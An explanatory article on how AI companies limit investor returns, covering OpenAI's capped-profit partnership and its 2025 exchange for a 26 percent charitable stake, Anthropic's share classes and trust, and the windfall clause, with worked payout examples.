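# Limits on investor returns at AI companies: profit caps, windfall clauses and nonprofit control

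## What a share in an AI company gives its owner, and what can be limited

A few artificial intelligence companies have changed what a share ordinarily gives its owner, either by limiting what investors can earn or by giving other people a say over where the money goes. The main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It capped what each investor could receive from 2019 to 2025, then replaced the cap with a large block of shares for a charity. Anthropic lets a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. Under a proposal called the windfall clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of any enormous profits it later made.

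### Money and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it usually carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are claims to money from dividends (payments out of profit), buybacks (the company's purchases of its own shares) and a sale of the whole company. Control rights are powers to elect the directors (who oversee the company and appoint its chief executive), approve big transactions such as mergers, and change the charter. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It sets out the classes of shares and the rights attached to each.

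Shareholders are paid last. Staff, suppliers, lenders and the tax authorities are owed definite amounts, and shareholders own whatever remains, which lawyers call a residual claim. That claim can be worth nothing in a bad year, but it has no upper limit in a very good one, because a lender who is owed $10 million gets no more than that however well the company does.

A charter can separate claims on a company's money from votes, as Anthropic's does. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, describes five classes. Class A, sold to the public, has one vote per share. Class N, mostly for business partners, has the same claim on money but no vote. Class F is a single share for a company that the co-founders own, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and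 no claim on money. Class T, which also has no claim on money, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) and elects a majority of the directors. Class E goes to employees and votes on only a few matters. Class A holders can never have more than 49.9 percent of the votes between them, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, so their shares are almost purely a claim on money.

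### Paper value, payouts and dilution

A company's paper value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On the first day of trading, the price reached $114.99, which put the company above $2 trillion, then fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It closed just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company's paper value rose and fell by hundreds of billions of dollars within hours, while Anthropic paid its shareholders nothing.

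Most of the money that changed hands went from investors to Anthropic. Buyers of Class A shares paid about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing holders who sold shares received the remaining $2 billion or so (Anthropic, 2026). The sellers' cash came from new investors, not from profits. Anthropic plans no dividends in the near term, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) reports.

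The difference between what a stake is worth on paper and the cash it pays out matters for any limit on returns. While a company reinvests everything it earns, there are no payouts to cap, but the cap should still lower the price at which an investor can sell the stake. A charity that owns shares may be immensely rich on paper and still have little to spend unless it sells some of them.

The same offering diluted existing owners, meaning that their percentage of the company fell because it issued new shares to others. Anthropic issued about 1.10 billion new Class A shares and sold another 313 million Class N shares to seven technology companies. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies roughly 18 billion shares in all, so the new ones make up about 8 percent. Someone who owned 10 percent beforehand and bought nothing would have ended up with about 9.2 percent. That owner is not necessarily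 poorer, since the company now has the buyers' cash, but has a smaller fraction of every future dollar, and that fraction shrinks again with each round of fundraising. The founders' Class F share, by contrast, keeps 50.1 percent of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty to act for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. American courts give them wide discretion in day-to-day matters. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) explains that under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors' decisions about spending, including charitable gifts. Directors have less discretion when somebody offers to buy the company. In an interview with Ortutay (2026) for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase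 of Twitter in 2022. In his view, even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders, and the law forbids it to distribute profits to the people who run it. It may earn a surplus, pay salaries and own a business, but the surplus has to serve its stated purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written about OpenAI, describes a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. But a nonprofit has no ownership stakes to sell. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's leaders set up a for-profit arm because they had concluded by 2019 that donations could not pay for frontier AI models.

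The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two, and is the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's present for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as a for-profit corporation whose managers must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A PBC board that received the Twitter offer could have considered the public benefit and the people affected as well as the price.

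The statute does not set how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. Directors satisfy their duty to shareholders and the company if their balancing decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake may sue over the balance. PBC status allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of the mission but does not require them to give up any particular amount. Nor does the statute limit dividends, buybacks or the price at which a shareholder may sell. At OpenAI's for-profit company, for example, all shareholders benefit proportionally from any increase in the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

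### Four kinds of limit

In a hypothetical example, investors put $10 million into a company called Tern and own all 100 of its shares. Tern has no debts, and some years later it pays out everything it has earned in a single payment. The payout is $60 million in a modest outcome and $1 billion in an extraordinary one. With no limit on their returns, the investors receive all of it.

Tern could have capped its investors' profits at ten times the sum they invested, with anything beyond that going to a charity. It could have promised to give away 20 percent of its profits above $200 million. It could have issued 25 of its 100 shares to a charity at the start, leaving the investors with 75 for the same $10 million. Or it could have let trustees who receive nothing from its profits elect most of the directors.

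| Arrangement at Tern | Investors' share of $60 million | Investors' share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $60 million | $1 billion |
| Cap at ten times the investment | $60 million | $100 million |
| 20 percent of profits above $200 million given away | $60 million | $840 million |
| Charity owns 25 of 100 shares | $45 million | $750 million |
| Trustees elect most directors | $60 million, unless the directors choose otherwise | $1 billion, unless the directors choose otherwise |

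The cap has no effect until the investors have made ten times their money, after which they receive nothing more. In the extraordinary outcome, the charity, which holds the residual claim, gets $900 million. If Tern later raises another $50 million on the same terms, the new investors could receive up to $500 million of the charity's part, leaving it with as little as $400 million. Investors who have reached the cap also have no financial reason to want Tern to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their windfall clause to avoid this by always letting the company keep part of each extra dollar.

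The charity's 25 shares give it part of Tern's value from the first dollar, with no upper limit. The investors hold fewer shares than they would if the charity had none, but the value of each share can also rise without limit. The charity risks dilution. If Tern sells 25 new shares to outsiders, the charity will own 25 of 125, and its stake will fall from a quarter to a fifth.

Control by trustees needs a qualification in the table, because it does not by itself change what investors receive. The directors the trustees elect might spend $300 million on safety research that earns nothing, leaving $700 million for the investors. They might also cut prices or hold back a profitable product. Or they might decide that Tern serves its mission best by growing as fast as possible, in which case the investors would collect the full $1 billion. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust did not present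 it as a limit on returns. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company wanted a structure that committed it to safety while still making profits for investors.

Real companies combine these approaches. OpenAI's 2019 partnership capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their investment, and was controlled by a nonprofit. Anthropic has added a charitable block of about 5 percent of its shares to the Trust.

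### Why anyone would want a limit

The motive for limiting returns is much the same in every case. Some people who work on AI think it could eventually do most of the work that humans are now paid to do. Income that today goes to many millions of workers would then go to whoever owns the systems, and a company far enough ahead might capture a noticeable part of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Its shareholders hold the residual claim, so whatever remained after costs and taxes would be theirs by default. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the ownership of capital is already highly concentrated, and that humanity at large would have borne the risks of the technology. When OpenAI (2019) announced its cap, it expected that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and staff.

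The usual objection to limits is that they make capital harder to raise, and AI companies need a great deal of it. Tern shows why this is a serious worry. Suppose an investor sees a 10 percent chance of the extraordinary outcome and a 90 percent chance of getting nothing. Without a limit, the $10 million stake has an average payout of $100 million. Taken separately, the charity's shares reduce that to $75 million, the promise to give away profits above the threshold reduces it to $84 million, and the ten-times cap reduces it to $10 million. Under that cap, the investor only gets the money back on average, and nobody would take such a risk for that. A 100-times cap would have cost Tern's investors nothing, even in the extraordinary outcome. How much a cap deters investors depends on how high it is relative to the odds of success, and OpenAI defended its 100-times cap as commensurate with the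 risks.

OpenAI itself later raised the objection in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (December 2024), writing that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of capital it was seeking. OpenAI was arguing for a change it wanted to make, so this is not neutral evidence. Fortune (2024) thought the structure and the cap might have put some investors off, but noted that OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion, at the time the largest venture capital round in history. The cap was still in force when OpenAI raised that money.

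Limits on control seem to deter investors less than profit caps do. Before Anthropic's offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and Ortutay reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives more power to the board. Anthropic then priced its shares above the prospectus range of $70 to $78, and the offering and the private sale together raised about $119.5 billion. We can't tell whether the shares would have sold for more without the Trust. The sale is evidence about limits on votes but weak evidence about profit caps, since Anthropic's buyers accepted no ceiling on what they could earn.

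### Binding and holding

Each of these arrangements raises the questions of whether the limit would bind (reduce what investors would otherwise receive) and whether it would hold (survive attempts to amend, avoid or ignore it).

If Tern pays out $60 million, the ten-times cap does not bind and the investors have no reason to fight it. If it pays out $1 billion, the cap keeps $900 million from them, which gives them a strong reason to get rid of it. They might press the directors to amend the agreement, or leave it intact and move the profitable business into a new company that never signed it. Tern might also pay them more than the cap allows if nobody with the right to sue was watching. A limit that never binds can last for decades without anyone learning whether it was strong. OpenAI left itself room to change its cap when it wrote in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation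 as the world changes", and six years later it replaced the cap with ordinary shares.

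## OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI announced its profit cap on 11 March 2019, together with a new company, OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people. Its researchers had found that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and to grow much faster than its founders had planned. It wanted to raise that money from investors while still serving its mission, and it knew of no existing legal structure that suitably balanced the two.

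OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which put it in charge of the business. The investors and employees were limited partners, which gave them a claim on the profits but no control over the business.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a more dramatic reason for capping the limited partners' returns. He thought a company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI) might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

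### What the investors agreed to

OpenAI agreed a cap on returns with each investor in advance, rather than setting one for the whole company. In the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later, as it made progress. Two investors who put in the same sum in different years could therefore have very different caps. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

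In its announcement, OpenAI named two of its investors, Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. A fuller list, with amounts, became public in 2026 in an exhibit from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn from charity to business. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, Khosla and Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a fund of the startup investor Y Combinator $10 million, and a trust of Google engineer Paul Buchheit $3 million. Together, the five invested $133 million and could have received at most $13.3 billion in return.

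Whether a cap of 100 times the investment was too generous depends on the odds of success. An investor who will either reach the cap or lose everything breaks even on average with a 1 in 100 chance of success under a cap of 100 times, 1 in 20 under a cap of 20 times, and about 1 in 6 under a cap of 6 times. A laboratory with no product could argue for a cap of 100 times, but the argument would weaken once the laboratory had paying customers.

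TechCrunch was sceptical on the day of the announcement. An investor who put in $10 million would have to collect $1 billion before the cap had any effect, and TechCrunch could see why some people considered the structure limited "in name only". It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals.

Investors' returns were capped, but they were not guaranteed any return. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a term sheet, or summary of the proposed terms, that Altman sent Musk in August 2018. A large box at the top advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Under these terms, OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research, and its board owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit.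 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the term sheet and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

OpenAI also limited who could decide on payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, explicitly including decisions about paying investors and employees. In the early years, this was probably a stronger protection than the cap, because directors without stakes could refuse to pay investors anything while OpenAI needed the money. A 100-times cap would not limit payouts until investors had received 100 times their investment.

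Under the rule, no more than three of OpenAI's eight directors in March 2019 could have held stakes. One of the eight was Hoffman, whose foundation was among the largest investors in the first round. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether a stake held through a charity counted. Hoffman would not have received the foundation's profits himself, but he might still have wanted it to earn them.

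### Calculating a payout

For any one investor, the cap comes down to a short formula:

*payout = the smaller of (share × total distributions) and (cap multiple × investment)*

Distributions are profits that the partnership actually hands over to its members, added up over all the years.

The Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, and its returns were capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If its share of distributions eventually came to $2 billion, the fund would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the rest. If its share came to only $400 million, the fund would keep all of it. A later investor who put in the same $10 million with a cap of 6 times would receive at most $60 million, so $1.94 billion of a $2 billion share would go to the nonprofit.

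Real payouts would have been more complicated, because OpenAI had to decide whether the money left after an investor reached its cap went straight to the nonprofit or first to other investors still below their caps. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that "any excess returns" would go to the nonprofit, which seems to describe the first arrangement. Under the terms it agreed with Microsoft in 2023, the nonprofit would receive nearly all of its money only after the other investors had reached their caps.

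### Employees' profit participation units

OpenAI also capped its employees' returns. Instead of shares, the company gave them profit participation units (PPUs), which Sherwood News compares to profit interest units, a type of pay that resembles equity. A PPU was a claim on future profits, so its holder would receive nothing unless OpenAI made a profit or someone bought the unit.

An employee's profit cap seems to have depended on when they joined. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest employees had the same 100-times cap as the first investors. By 2023, recruits received units capped at ten times their value when granted. Someone granted $2 million of units could make at most $20 million from them and could not sell any during the first two years.

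In practice, employees made money by selling their holdings to outside investors. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of their holdings to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, at a price that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The money came from SoftBank rather than from a distribution of OpenAI's profits.

Employees' equity made up a large part of OpenAI's value. In November 2023, after the board briefly dismissed Altman, Microsoft discussed hiring most of OpenAI's staff. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes messages in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying them for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including the vested holding of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Investors were then discussing a deal that would value OpenAI at about $90 billion,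 so the staff held about 30 percent of the company on paper.

Like Tern's capped investors, employees who reached their cap had no financial reason to want the company to earn more. An engineer who received units when OpenAI was worth $9 billion would have reached the cap at a valuation of $90 billion, and it would then have made sense to sell at the first opportunity.

### Microsoft's caps

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. The figure became public in 2026, when a court unsealed evidence in Musk's case. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, the cap was 20 times the investment, and OpenAI left it out of the announcement at Microsoft's request. Microsoft invested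 another $2 billion in March 2021, which neither company announced, and $10 billion in 2023. Returns on these two investments were capped at 6 times the amount invested.

The figures from Musk's lawyers match Microsoft's own, even though the lawyers had every reason to choose unflattering documents. The three caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for exactly that return in planning documents from early 2023. The total also helps clear up a confusing figure in Heath's article, where a heading puts the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at $500 billion. That figure comes from an account of a dinner with Altman in November 2018, months before the deal, and seems to have described the returns OpenAI would pay before the nonprofit got the rest.

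In an internal email that the filing quotes, Microsoft's finance chief called the 2019 profit cap neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic" and noted that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies.

The nonprofit had a capped claim in addition to its right to whatever was left at the end. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony about this claim from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk. The 2023 agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and capped the return on it at $6.08 billion, again 100 times.

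| Holder | Contribution | Cap multiple | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-round investors | $133 million | 100 | $13.3 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion, before yearly increases |
| The nonprofit | Intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | 100 | $6.08 billion, plus everything left after all other caps |

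### Who would have been paid first

The press reported parts of the payout order in January 2023, shortly before Microsoft confirmed its new investment. Semafor, citing anonymous sources, reported that Microsoft would receive 75 percent until it recovered its investment and 49 percent after that. Sacra's summary puts the earliest investors and employees ahead of Microsoft, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) likewise puts Michigan ahead of Microsoft. The filing by Musk's lawyers supports the 49 percent figure and adds that the nonprofit was to get 2 percent in the meantime.

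Put together, the reports suggest this order:

1. OpenAI pays the first-round investors and the earliest employees.
2. Microsoft takes about 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft takes 49 percent until it reaches its cap, while the nonprofit takes 2 percent.
4. Once all the other holders have reached their caps, the nonprofit takes everything.

This is a reconstruction, and parts of it are uncertain. Sacra's short account doesn't make clear whether the earliest investors would have received only their original investment before Microsoft was paid, or their full 100 times return. The difference is large, since the five first-round investors put in $133 million and had caps worth $13.3 billion.

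Schizer testified that OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to satisfy all the capped claims and reach the last step. Musk's lawyers put the total for outside investors at $261 billion, though the two figures may count different groups. On either figure, if OpenAI had distributed $200 billion, more than all but a very few companies have ever paid their owners, the nonprofit would have received only about $4 billion.

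Schizer pointed out that Microsoft's cap was about 15 times the nonprofit's and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth that much more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected in court to the way Musk's lawyer presented the $92 billion, because the investment could just as well have returned zero or less. His point about the risk is fair, at least for the money invested before ChatGPT. Schizer's comparison covers only the capped claims, but the nonprofit was supposed to get most of its money from the last step. The main weakness of the 2023 terms was how much OpenAI had to earn before reaching that step.

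OpenAI never published the partnership agreement, a list of caps or the order of payment. The claims in the table add up to about $111 billion. If Schizer's total is right, roughly $164 billion more could have gone to employees and other investors, on mostly unknown terms.

It is also unclear how far the cap limited Microsoft's total earnings from OpenAI. The two companies had a separate 80/20 revenue-sharing agreement, and public accounts do not establish whether payments under it counted towards the $92 billion. Microsoft also sold products built on OpenAI's models. In a 2023 news report carried by Newsio, Wells Fargo analyst Michael Turrin estimated that these could bring Microsoft more than $30 billion of new revenue a year, about half of it from its cloud business. A cap on Microsoft's returns from the partnership would not have applied to those sales, because they were Microsoft's own.

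### Lower caps, then rising ones

At first the terms for new investors became stricter, as OpenAI had predicted. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap on new investments. This is consistent with the 6-times cap on Microsoft's investment that March. The cap on new investments had fallen from 100 times to 20 times to 6 times in about two years.

Then OpenAI loosened its existing caps. *The Economist* and *The Information* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change at the time, but it came up at the trial three years later. Luciano-Adams describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board in which the $92 billion target was to rise with inflation, and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, noted that the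 20 percent increases would more than double the figure in less than four years. Four increases would multiply a cap by about 2.07, taking $92 billion to about $191 billion and a 6-times cap to more than 12 times.

Investors had a reasonable argument for some increase in the cap. OpenAI could reinvest its profits indefinitely, and a fixed cap is worth less the longer an investor waits to reach it. Receiving six times the original investment after five years is a return of about 43 percent a year, but after twenty years it is only about 9 percent, close to what an investor might hope to earn from ordinary shares at far less risk. Raising the cap in line with inflation or normal market returns would have solved this problem. A 20 percent annual increase is much more generous, and as Schizer testified, the extra money would have come out of what the nonprofit was due to receive at the end.

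The trial reports are clearest about Microsoft. *The Economist* said the increase also applied to the 100-times cap, and Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general, but no schedule for the first round has been published.

### Had the first investors reached 100 times?

In 2025 a commenter on an online forum argued that the 100-times cap had always been too low. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019 and $300 billion in 2025, the commenter reasoned, its value had risen at least a hundredfold and the first-round investors had already hit their limit.

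The starting value was probably lower than $3 billion, which seems at first to help the argument. Fortune (2023) cites a report that Khosla Ventures got a 5 percent stake for its $50 million, which would value the whole company at $1 billion. If Khosla had still owned 5 percent when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, its stake would have been worth $15 billion on paper, or 300 times the investment and three times the cap.

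But Khosla's percentage must have fallen as OpenAI brought in new investors and gave units to staff. A stake worth 100 times the investment, or $5 billion, would be about 1.7 percent of $300 billion. So the forum argument holds only if dilution had reduced Khosla's original percentage by no more than two-thirds.

The size of Khosla's stake in 2025 isn't public, but the later division of shares gives a rough idea. After October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company and the nonprofit held 26 percent. Employees and all other investors shared the remaining 47 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If only the Microsoft and nonprofit stakes had diluted Khosla's 5 percent, it would have fallen to about 2.35 percent. At a $300 billion valuation, that would have been worth $7 billion, well above the cap. But the 47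 percent also included the shares of later investors and years of grants to staff. If those had diluted Khosla's stake by another 30 percent, it would have been worth slightly less than the cap of 100 times the investment. Further dilution of that size is quite plausible, so the stake could have been worth more or less than the cap.

Dilution matters much less at higher valuations. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026. At that valuation, Khosla would have needed only about 0.6 percent of the company for a stake worth 100 times its investment, and would have fallen short only if dilution had removed more than about 88 percent of its original holding. TechCrunch's doubts were understandable in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product, but by 2026 a 100-times cap would have been a real limit if OpenAI had not already removed it.

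A more basic problem with the forum argument is that the cap applied to money paid out. OpenAI was still losing money in 2026, at a rate of $14 billion a year according to The Next Web, and there are no reports that it ever distributed profits to its first-round investors. Total distributions in the formula were zero or close to it, so these investors had used up little or none of their cap.

The claim itself also could not have been worth $15 billion while the cap was in force, because its holder could receive at most $5 billion. A buyer would pay much less than that if the money was years away. For example, a buyer who was certain of receiving the full $5 billion in ten years and wanted a return of 15 percent a year would pay about $1.2 billion, or 25 times what Khosla had invested. A headline valuation of $300 billion applies the price of the newest investors' claims to the whole company,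 including older claims with different caps, so multiplying it by an early investor's percentage is misleading.

The court exhibit lists $2 billion as the target redemption value of the University of Michigan's $20 million investment. That is 100 times the investment, the most Michigan could have received under the first-round cap. News reports made a similar mistake with this figure. The Next Web wrote that the investment was now worth $2 billion, and Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gave $2 billion as its estimated value when OpenAI goes public. Its present value depends on how many ordinary shares Michigan received when OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025.

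## How OpenAI's cap was exchanged for a 26 percent charitable stake

OpenAI abolished its caps on 28 October 2025 by exchanging the old claims on its profits for ordinary shares, a deal it called the recapitalization. Investors and employees gave up their capped interests, and the nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the caps. In return, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the price rises far enough by 2040. OpenAI had first proposed quite different terms, and it reached these only after a year of talks with investors, Microsoft and two state attorneys general.

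### Investors who wanted ordinary shares

OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors in its recent funding rounds had declined to invest because it could not offer them "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a near-term change of structure. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

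OpenAI had most recently raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a much larger round, led by SoftBank, in March 2025. The conditions make the 2024 round weaker evidence that investors would tolerate a cap, because investors who expect a cap to disappear have not really accepted it.

OpenAI was asking a regulator for permission when it wrote the letter, so it had a reason to exaggerate. SoftBank's conduct is better evidence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank approved a $22.5 billion payment a few days before the recapitalization closed, on condition that it did. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the business. SoftBank evidently accepted that, as Anthropic's investors later accepted a trust that elects most of the directors, but it was not willing to put in the $22.5 billion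 while the old claims on profits remained.

### The first plan and its reversal

According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Sam Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board and to receive shares worth billions of dollars. That December, OpenAI argued publicly for a new structure in which the for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would no longer oversee it.

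OpenAI could not easily make this exchange alone, because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

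In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, credited "engagement and prompting" by her office and Bonta's. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after serious deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both offices.

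The reversal settled who would control OpenAI but not who would get the money. OpenAI still meant to replace the capped interests with ordinary shares, and in May it promised only that the nonprofit would be a "significant shareholder" in the new company. On 11 September, board chair Bret Taylor gave the first figure, writing that the stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). He did not give a percentage, which makes the figure hard to interpret, because $100 billion is a third of a company worth $300 billion but only a fifth of one worth $500 billion.

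OpenAI also needed an agreement with Microsoft, whose 2019 partnership gave it extensive rights over OpenAI's work and restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. Fortune reports that the new agreement lifted a key fundraising restriction and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, now including any AGI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

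California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day Jennings announced that Delaware would not object either, and OpenAI closed the deal. The two attorneys general set conditions that mostly concern control and safety. Altman reportedly received no shares.

### Who gave up what

| Holder | Before the recapitalization | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | A capped claim of up to $6.08 billion, plus everything left after all the caps | About 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and the warrant |
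| Microsoft | A claim capped at $92 billion, before yearly increases | About 27 percent, worth about $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | Capped claims, on mostly unpublished terms | About 47 percent, worth about $235 billion |

The dollar values are based on a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. They are paper values, whereas the caps limited actual payouts.

OpenAI had described the nonprofit's charitable assets as mainly its "capped and residual equity stakes". The capped stake was small, and its size was based on an independent valuation. The residual stake could have been worth trillions, and the nonprofit exchanged it for a 26 percent stake in the company.

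As far as outsiders can reconstruct the 2023 terms, investors and employees would have received about 98 percent of the profits until they reached their caps, and nothing after that. Now they own 74 percent of the company, however successful it becomes. They gave up about a quarter of the profits in a moderately good outcome and gained roughly three-quarters of the profits in an extremely good one.

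Microsoft's new stake was worth more on paper than the $92 billion allowed under its original caps, and its value can now grow without limit. SiliconANGLE describes the fall in Microsoft's stake from 32 percent to about 27 percent as a concession in exchange for better terms elsewhere, although new investors' money would have diluted Microsoft anyway. OpenAI has not published the rate at which each capped interest converted into ordinary shares, so we can't tell whether first-round investors got a better rate than later ones with much lower caps.

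The Foundation's shares have since risen in value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The nonprofit began that year with about $14 million. On 31 December it had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, $167 billion in all. If the $140.2 billion in shares was still 26 percent of the company, OpenAI was worth about $539 billion.

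At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion. But OpenAI had issued new shares by then. If dilution had reduced the stake to 22.5 percent, for example, it would have been worth about $192 billion.

### How the warrant works

According to OpenAI's website, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 17 percent a year until late 2040.

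The condition is based on the share price, although OpenAI also calls it a "valuation milestone". Ten times $500 billion is $5 trillion, but the company would have to be worth more than that if it had issued new shares. If the number of shares grew by half over the 15 years, a tenfold rise in the share price would value the company at $7.5 trillion.

What the Foundation receives from the warrant also depends on when the share price is measured. OpenAI describes a warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price exceeds that price "at expiration (15 years)". If the share price rose fifteenfold by 2035 but fell back to nine times its starting level by 2040, the Foundation would receive no additional equity under OpenAI's description.

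Holders often settle warrants of this kind without paying any cash. They receive just enough shares to cover their gain:

*new shares = shares covered × (final price − set price) ÷ final price*

If the Foundation's warrant works this way and the set price is exactly ten times the starting price, it would yield no shares at that price and gradually more as the share price rose above it. A warrant covering 100 million shares would produce about 17 million at twelve times the starting price, 50 million at twenty times and 90 million at a hundred times, but never more than 100 million. The warrant can therefore raise the nonprofit's percentage of the company only by a limited amount, whereas the old residual claim gave it every further dollar once all the caps had been reached.

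OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot calculate that limit. It also has not disclosed the set price or what happens if someone buys the company before 2040. A company's share price tends to fall when it pays dividends, so a hugely profitable OpenAI that paid large ones might never reach the set price. Warrants often include an adjustment for this, but the public description does not mention one.

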